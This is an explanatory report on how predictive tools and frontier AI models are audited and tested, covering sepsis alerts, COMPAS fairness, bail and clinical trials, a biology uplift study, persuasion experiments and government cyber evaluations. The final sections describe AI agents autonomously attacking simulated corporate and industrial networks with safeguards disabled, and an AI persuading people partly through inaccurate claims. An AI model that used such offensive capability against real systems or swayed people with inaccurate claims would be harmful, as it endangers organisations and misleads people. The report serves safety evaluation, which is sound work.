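Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why Epic had reported higher accuracy than the Michigan researchers found. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and discarded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Singh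 said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question. A model can score well on Epic's measure by relying on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

A later Michigan study supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients.

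Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The revised version performed better at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. When the cut-off at each system was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. After accounting for how common sepsis was in each group, the researchers found no clear sign that the revised version worked worse for patients of a particular race, sex or age.

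The results still varied a good deal between hospitals. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The audit left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model for them. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

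The revised model's measured accuracy may also be inflated because doctors saw its alerts during the study. The standard definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor orders antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert could prompt those orders, making the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

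In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying three Massachusetts hospitals that ran the revised model without showing anyone its alerts. They analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The usual method gives each stay a single score, which is the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86.

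That method ignores false alerts earlier in a patient's stay if the patient later develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for false alerts about them. The researchers therefore checked every hour of each stay to see whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true alert rose from six to 24. When they silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

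| Audit | Version of the model | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021, by hospital stay | Original | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, by encounter | Original | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
| Wong and colleagues, by encounter | Revised, adjusted to each site | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, by hospital stay | Revised, not adjusted | 0.86 | 14.5% |
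| Tuttle and colleagues, hour by hour | Revised, not adjusted | 0.62 | 4% |

The last two rows are for the same software in the same hospitals. The whole-stay result may matter more to a hospital deciding whom to put on a watch list, and the hour-by-hour result to a nurse, who has to respond to each alert. The hour-by-hour result may also be unusually low. When Wong and colleagues did a similar analysis of individual predictions from the locally adjusted version, looking 12 hours ahead, they got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

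No audit in the table measured whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

COMPAS is a set of scores that the company Northpointe developed for criminal courts. Its best-known scale rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked which people were charged with a new crime within two years and counted anyone who scored above 4 as flagged.

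Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people because it tended to overstate the danger they posed and understate the danger White people posed.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. The company compared the shares of flagged Black and White defendants who went on to reoffend and found them about equal, so a flag meant the same thing to a judge whatever the defendant's race. Flores and colleagues also defended COMPAS because it was calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often.

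Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had described the data correctly. Using ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, she confirmed that the scores were roughly calibrated, that flags were about equally reliable for each group, and that the error rates were far apart. She then proved that these facts were connected by an equation:

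FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols stand for four proportions within one group of defendants:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool did not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flagged.

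Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 600 people reoffend and 600 do not. The tool flags 65% of those who reoffend, or 390 people. They make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 650 people in all, including 260 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 260 out of 600, or about 43%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.4, and the same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 29%.

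| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 390 | 312 |
| Everyone flagged | 650 | 520 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 260 | 208 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The tool passes Northpointe's test of equal treatment, but someone who will not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The first group's higher base rate leads to more correct flags. Because the PPV is fixed, false flags rise in proportion, and they are spread among fewer people who will not reoffend.

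In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With rates that different, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's. Some critics said ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk, but Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at that cut-off too. Two other teams also found, at about the same time, that such fairness tests conflict.

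A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. In the invented example, lowering the first group's rate to 29% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing about 57% of its reoffenders, compared with 35% in the second group. More accurate predictions would help more. With a PPV of 0.9 in both groups and the same FNR, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 5%. The rates would still differ, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

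The equation doesn't show which kind of equality a court should want. A judge who has to act on a flag has reason to care whether it is equally reliable for every defendant, while a defendant who wouldn't reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people a harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between the groups is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If a flag in the invented example meant 30 days in jail and everybody else went free, people in the first group who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 4.3 more days in jail than their counterparts in the second.

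The harm an error does also depends on how the score is used. Federal courts use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide who needs more help after a conviction. If being flagged leads to support instead of punishment, a false positive does less harm, and the people the tool misses have more reason to complain.

The base rates themselves may be misleading, because courts record arrests and charges, not everything people do. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have higher recorded reoffending even if they behave the same as people elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues give policing as another example of a faulty target, alongside their own finding about health costs. A tool can pass Northpointe's test on such data and still overstate the danger one group poses. ProPublica's test has the same weakness, since it also uses recorded charges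 to identify mistaken flags.

Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS risk assessment tool, is now called equivant. A larger change has been in how researchers discuss fairness. Auditors who report that a tool is fair now have to say which measure of fairness they used.

### A forecast of where crime would happen

Some police forces have used software that predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will be involved. In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a small area and a police shift. Fewer than 100, or less than half a per cent, matched a crime of that type later reported there.

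Serious crime in one small area during one shift is rare, so a low success rate is partly to be expected. It would be more useful to compare the predictions with places chosen by officers or from a simple map of past crimes. Patrols could also have lowered the success rate by preventing predicted crimes, although a police captain told The Markup that the department had hardly used the predictions. The audit gives good reason to doubt that the predictions were worth paying for, but it does not measure harm to residents. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

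### Hiring tools and New York City's audit law

Hiring tools are harder to audit because employers seldom share their data and never find out how the people they rejected would have performed. Much of the evidence therefore comes from companies' own tests or from outsiders who run made-up applications through a tool.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Amazon developed a tool to vet job applicants by looking for patterns in ten years of résumés, most of which came from men. In 2015 the company realised that the tool was excluding women and decided against automating its hiring. Because Amazon abandoned the plan, the case is not evidence of how many women such tools have kept out of jobs.

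Researchers have also tested tools that score recorded video interviews, and found that applicants could raise their scores by putting on glasses or placing more books on the shelf behind them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann answered one tool's question by reading an irrelevant Wikipedia article aloud in German, and consistently received high scores. These experiments need no data from the employer. They are strong evidence that a tool measures something other than ability, but they can't show how many real applicants lost a job as a result.

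New York City tried to solve the problem of access with a law. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool.

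The published summaries give selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, together with an "impact ratio", which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 25% of women and 20% of men, the ratio for men is 0.8. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, note that American guidance on fair employment treats four fifths as the lowest acceptable ratio. Local Law 144 does not require any particular result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

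An impact ratio also provides less information than the audits of COMPAS or the sepsis model, because it shows which applicants passed but not which could have done the job. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from it. A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless but would still have an impact ratio close to 1. The required audits also do not cover age or disability.

Few employers have published even this much. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and the law lets each employer decide whether a tool plays a large enough part in its decisions to count, so the students couldn't tell whether an employer that published nothing had broken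 the law. Employers with poor ratios also have the most to gain from not publishing, so the published audits are unlikely to be typical.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its law on automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, so most of the difference came from how carefully each had looked. The department had relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to find such violations because applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

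### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Hospitals can see whether a patient the model did not flag develops sepsis, but courts and employers can observe only the outcomes that their own decisions allow. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have come to the hearing. If judges detained the riskiest people for reasons that do not appear in the file, such as how they behaved in court, the defendants they released do not represent everyone with the same score.

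An error rate alone also can't show whether a tool made things worse. Judges detained people before COMPAS existed, and employers rejected applicants before they used predictive tools. Measuring the harm a tool adds requires knowing what the same judge or employer would have decided without it. Obermeyer and colleagues came close to this when they compared actual enrolment with random selection among patients with similar scores, but the doctors in their study had also seen information from the tool. Randomised trials, in which some judges or clinicians receive the scores and others don't, can measure the added harm more directly.

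The audits also come from places that had data and shared them, either willingly or because they had to. A health system that checks its sepsis alarm probably takes more care with it than one that never does. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them first. There is no sound way to extrapolate from these audits to a national total of people wrongly rejected, detained or left untreated. That total could be larger or smaller than the published cases suggest.

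### The argument against predicting people

Most of the audits above treat a faulty tool as something to repair. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use "predictive optimization" to mean machine learning that predicts a person's future to make a decision about that person. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they compiled 47 applications in eight fields, including criminal justice, health care, welfare and the workplace, and concluded that such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor later drew on this collection to argue that AI spreads slowly.

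Developers usually justify these tools by their accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and her co-authors argue that the tools often fail by those same standards, and identify seven recurring faults. Several match the cases already described. An accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision, as when the pneumonia model recommended sending asthmatics home. A developer that cannot measure what it cares about may substitute something else, as happened with health costs. The people a tool scores may also differ from those in its training data. Their example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that was meant to predict child maltreatment. It was trained only on data from low-income families who used public services, and it disproportionately singled out such families.

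People's lives may also be hard to predict, however much data a developer collects. Technical adjustments cannot remove every unfair difference between groups, which is consistent with Chouldechova's equation. People often have no effective way to contest a decision, and they can change their behaviour to suit the tool, as an applicant might by buying a bookshelf. Because these faults are so common, Wang and her co-authors want developers and deployers to have to show that a tool is not harmful, rather than critics having to show that it is.

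Their collection shows that the same faults recur in very different fields, but it is not a random sample, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of predictive systems fail. Some faults are easier to correct than others. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from their audit that biases of the kind they found "are fixable", citing the 84% reduction. Epic's revised model also did better than the original at all four health systems that compared them. Both results show that these faults are not inherent in prediction.

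People also make predictions, and theirs may be worse than a model's. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), trained a model on bail cases from New York City. They couldn't observe whether detained defendants would have missed court, so they compared judges, who receive cases more or less by chance but differ in how many people they release. This let them see what happened when lenient judges released people whom stricter judges would have detained. In their simulation, following the model's ranking could have cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% without increasing missed appearances.

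If those figures are roughly right, refusing to use a score would also harm defendants, because judges would keep detaining many people who pose little risk. But the simulation assumes that judges would follow the model's recommendations, and people often use a tool differently from how its designers intended, as the doctors in Obermeyer's hospital and the police in Plainfield did. It also assumes that courts should base detention on the risk of a missed hearing. Wang and her co-authors would question that, since a text message reminder or a lift to the courthouse might get the same person to the hearing without jail.

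The reply therefore works best where a tool predicts something that matters in itself, someone has compared it with human decisions where it will be used, and the people it affects can challenge the result. Few of the tools described here meet all three conditions. That is a reason to put the burden of proof on developers and deployers, as Wang and her co-authors propose, but it does not justify their broader suspicion of every system that predicts what a person will do.

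## Randomised trials of both kinds of system

Audits don't show what people would have decided without a scoring tool. Comparing courts that use one with courts that don't can't show this reliably either, because the courts may also differ in their judges, caseloads or jail space. A randomised trial assigns the tool to cases by chance, so the cases with and without it should be alike on average in everything else, including facts that nobody recorded. If decisions in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the tool caused the difference.

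Researchers use the same design to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful or sensitive task with a frontier model than without it. They set all participants the same task and give a random half of them the model. The other half can usually still use ordinary resources such as search engines, because somebody planning an attack would have those anyway. If 10% succeed with a search engine alone and 15% succeed when they also have a model, the uplift is five percentage points. Researchers often report it as a risk ratio, here 1.5, where "risk" means the probability of succeeding.

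### A risk score for bail hearings

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score for bail hearings, and the foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6. It also adds a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policies to recommend either a signature bond (a promise to return) or cash bail (a deposit the defendant must pay to leave jail).

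Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues believed this was the first randomised trial of such a score in real hearings (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not manipulate them.

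Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it, and they concluded that the PSA had little overall effect. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data and found some changes in decisions that the totals did not show. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are the shares of defendants who received cash bail.

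| What the PSA recommended | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge's agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase was probably between 2 and 10 points. Some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, and the two shifts almost cancelled out.

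Agreeing with a score more often helps only if the score is right, but nobody can see what a defendant who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment helps with this problem because the share of defendants who would commit a new crime on a signature bond should be about the same whether or not the judge sees the PSA. If fewer of them get signature bonds when the judge sees it, more of them must be getting cash bail. In Imai and colleagues' published counts, defendants who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime made up 22.4% of cases without the PSA and 21.3% with it. Those who got a signature bond and did not commit a new crime made up 52.4% without it and 53.1% with it. Signature bonds for people who would commit a new crime and cash bail for people who would not therefore each fell by about one point or less, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael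 and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed hearings.

The researchers also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. They estimated the same for Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, when it was given the same facts about each defendant. This evidence is less direct because software did not decide any case in the trial and the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits for the difference.

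Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results for the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The effect on decisions was clearer than in the first year but still modest. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime while their cases were open, compared with 27% of the others. The researchers found no significant change in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness either.

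Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The PSA may have been poor at telling defendants apart, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also deter very few people. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the kind of bond they got. If so, even a perfectly accurate score could have done little to reduce crime or missed hearings through the bail decision.

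They also conclude that the PSA caused no harm. The averages support that conclusion, but they can hide losses for some defendants. Among the defendants who scored 5, the share who had to deposit up to $500 rose from 19% to 30%. The trial also compares the PSA with the judge's unaided decisions, so it can't show whether those decisions were fair.

The county ended randomisation before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that from January 2020 the court would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody.

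The Dane County result seems typical, although it comes from one place and one score. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. This weakens both the fear that judges will simply obey a biased score and the hopes raised by the New York simulation of Kleinberg and colleagues, which assumed that judges would follow the model. In Dane County, the judge went against about a quarter of the recommendations after seeing them.

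### Bad advice to clinicians, and the case of hiring

Clinicians were more easily misled in another experiment, in which Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave some of them a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions.

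pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary on a patient-safety website, gives the results. A standard model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided performance. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Both changes were statistically significant.

Explanations did not restore the clinicians' accuracy, although regulators have hoped that explanations would help people catch such errors. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

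If the same effects held on a ward where the model was sound for most patients and biased for the rest, the loss would outweigh the gain once the bias affected more than about 28% of patients. The experiment doesn't show how often real models are that bad, because the researchers built the bias in. The clinicians also worked from case descriptions, so they couldn't re-examine a patient when something looked odd. The experiment is still good evidence that having a professional make the final decision does not by itself protect patients from a faulty model.

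Hiring is well suited to a randomised trial. An employer can interview a random sample of the applicants its tool would reject to find out how many would pass. A court would find it much harder to release a random sample of the people it considers dangerous. Managers can overrule a hiring tool, so how they respond to its advice matters as much as it does in court. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite research on hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li as one reason to expect people to selectively ignore recommendations. If they do, even an accurate tool may not improve decisions.

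### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies' tests had not settled whether models could help novices make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a harmless stand-in for that work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represent how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

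The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group with internet access and 77 to a group that could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders, but Hong and colleagues state that neither funder had authority over the design.

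The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. Taken at face value, the risk ratio of 0.79 would mean that models made success less likely, but two more successes in the model group would have pushed it above 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, that corresponds to a success rate with a model of under 2% to about 17%.

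The tasks turned out much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers chose a statistical model to pool the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the true effect was positive. Such analyses deserve less trust than registered ones, because researchers can combine the same data in many ways, but several alternative models gave similar pooled estimates. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate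 steps tracked. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was limited. The models gave useful instructions for some tasks but often made technical errors in another, which a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

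The trial does not show that the models were dangerous, but it doesn't rule that out either. Even if the 1.4 estimate is right, it concerns separate exercises in an equipped laboratory where the researchers supplied the materials. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and join the steps together. But the confidence interval includes more than a doubling of the success rate, and an attacker might have more training, more time or more practice in getting good answers from a model.

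The models have also changed since the trial, in which participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because newer tools designed for biology make fewer errors. Their best-supported finding is that models that beat experts on written biology tests in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

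### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can let a model try to change people's real opinions without putting anyone in danger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

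The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. It made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12, which suggests that much of its persuasiveness came from the volume of information. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

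When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also volunteered for paid studies, in which the conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people in a text chat, but much weaker evidence that it could swing an election. They also measure something slightly different from uplift, because the AI replaced the human persuader instead of helping one.

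### Real decisions and stand-ins

The Dane County trial measured how defendants fared in real hearings, which is what worries critics of risk scores. No ethical trial could measure the harm from a biological attack. To estimate deaths using Hong and colleagues' result, a regulator would have to assume that paid students resemble attackers, that success at separate tasks predicts success at the whole project, and that a finished weapon would work. The estimate could be too high, because switching off the safety classifiers probably made the models more helpful than the versions most people can use, or too low, because the eight-week limit gave participants less time than a determined group might take.

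The divide between direct measurement and stand-ins does not exactly match the divide between predictive systems and frontier models. The clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions, whereas the people who talked to Hackenburg's AI donated real money.

The bail and laboratory trials both found no significant effect on their main outcomes, but the bail trial supports a much firmer conclusion because it recorded far more events. In Dane County, 523 defendants committed a new crime in the first year, whereas only nine people completed the core laboratory sequence. The Dane County counts give a risk ratio for new crime of 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.84 to 1.13, so a large average effect of the PSA on crime there is unlikely. A large effect of models on novices remains possible, although the laboratory trial makes a fivefold increase hard to believe for the models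 and users it tested. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Trials of frontier models can also take too long. Danser and colleagues published their final results more than six years after the Dane County trial began, and those results still applied to the PSA that judges had used. In that time, the developer of a frontier model would have replaced it many times. Shorter trials that repeated the same tasks with each new generation of models could show whether uplift was growing, even if nobody knew how much of it would carry over to a real attack.

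## Laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities in frontier models

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under controlled conditions. It is usually quicker than a trial with human participants because the model does the task alone, and researchers can repeat it on each new model.

### From a feared attack to a score

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might cause a disaster and what they would have to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, lists three catastrophic cyber scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Evaluators can't stage these events, so they identify the skills an attacker would need, such as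 finding an unknown flaw in a program, and build harmless tasks that require the same skills.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, built a task called The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated company computer network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to a full takeover, and would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the goal as extracting sensitive data from a protected database.

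The model works as an agent, in the same kind of loop as the court clerk's assistant described earlier, but its commands run on the simulated network. It has ordinary security-testing programs and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its tokens.

AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end. The number of completed runs rises sharply when a model gets slightly better at each step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed each step 96% of the time would finish 27% of its runs, and raising that rate to 98% would let it finish 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but this effect occurs to some degree in any long chain of steps.

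Developers also set thresholds in advance for acting on test results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a High and a Critical level of ability in several fields, and each level requires stronger safeguards. For some tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

### Results on the simulated networks

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a result AISI reported in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI published results for a harder network called Zero Energy.

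| Simulated network | Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
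| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between three and six completions would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system that the older version failed to finish. The older version's failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers.

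The results also depend on how much computing the evaluators use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in computing added a roughly constant amount of progress. The researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped, so a model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

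The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy fills part of this gap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber authority, helped review the design. The network's computers had automated protection, and the designers had not planted a route through the network. The models received only a goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier networks. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra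 took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A set-up error also made the test easier than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models started with more access to internal systems than planned, although they still had no login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

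Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the simulation is little reassurance to a company with old software and no security team.

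### OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

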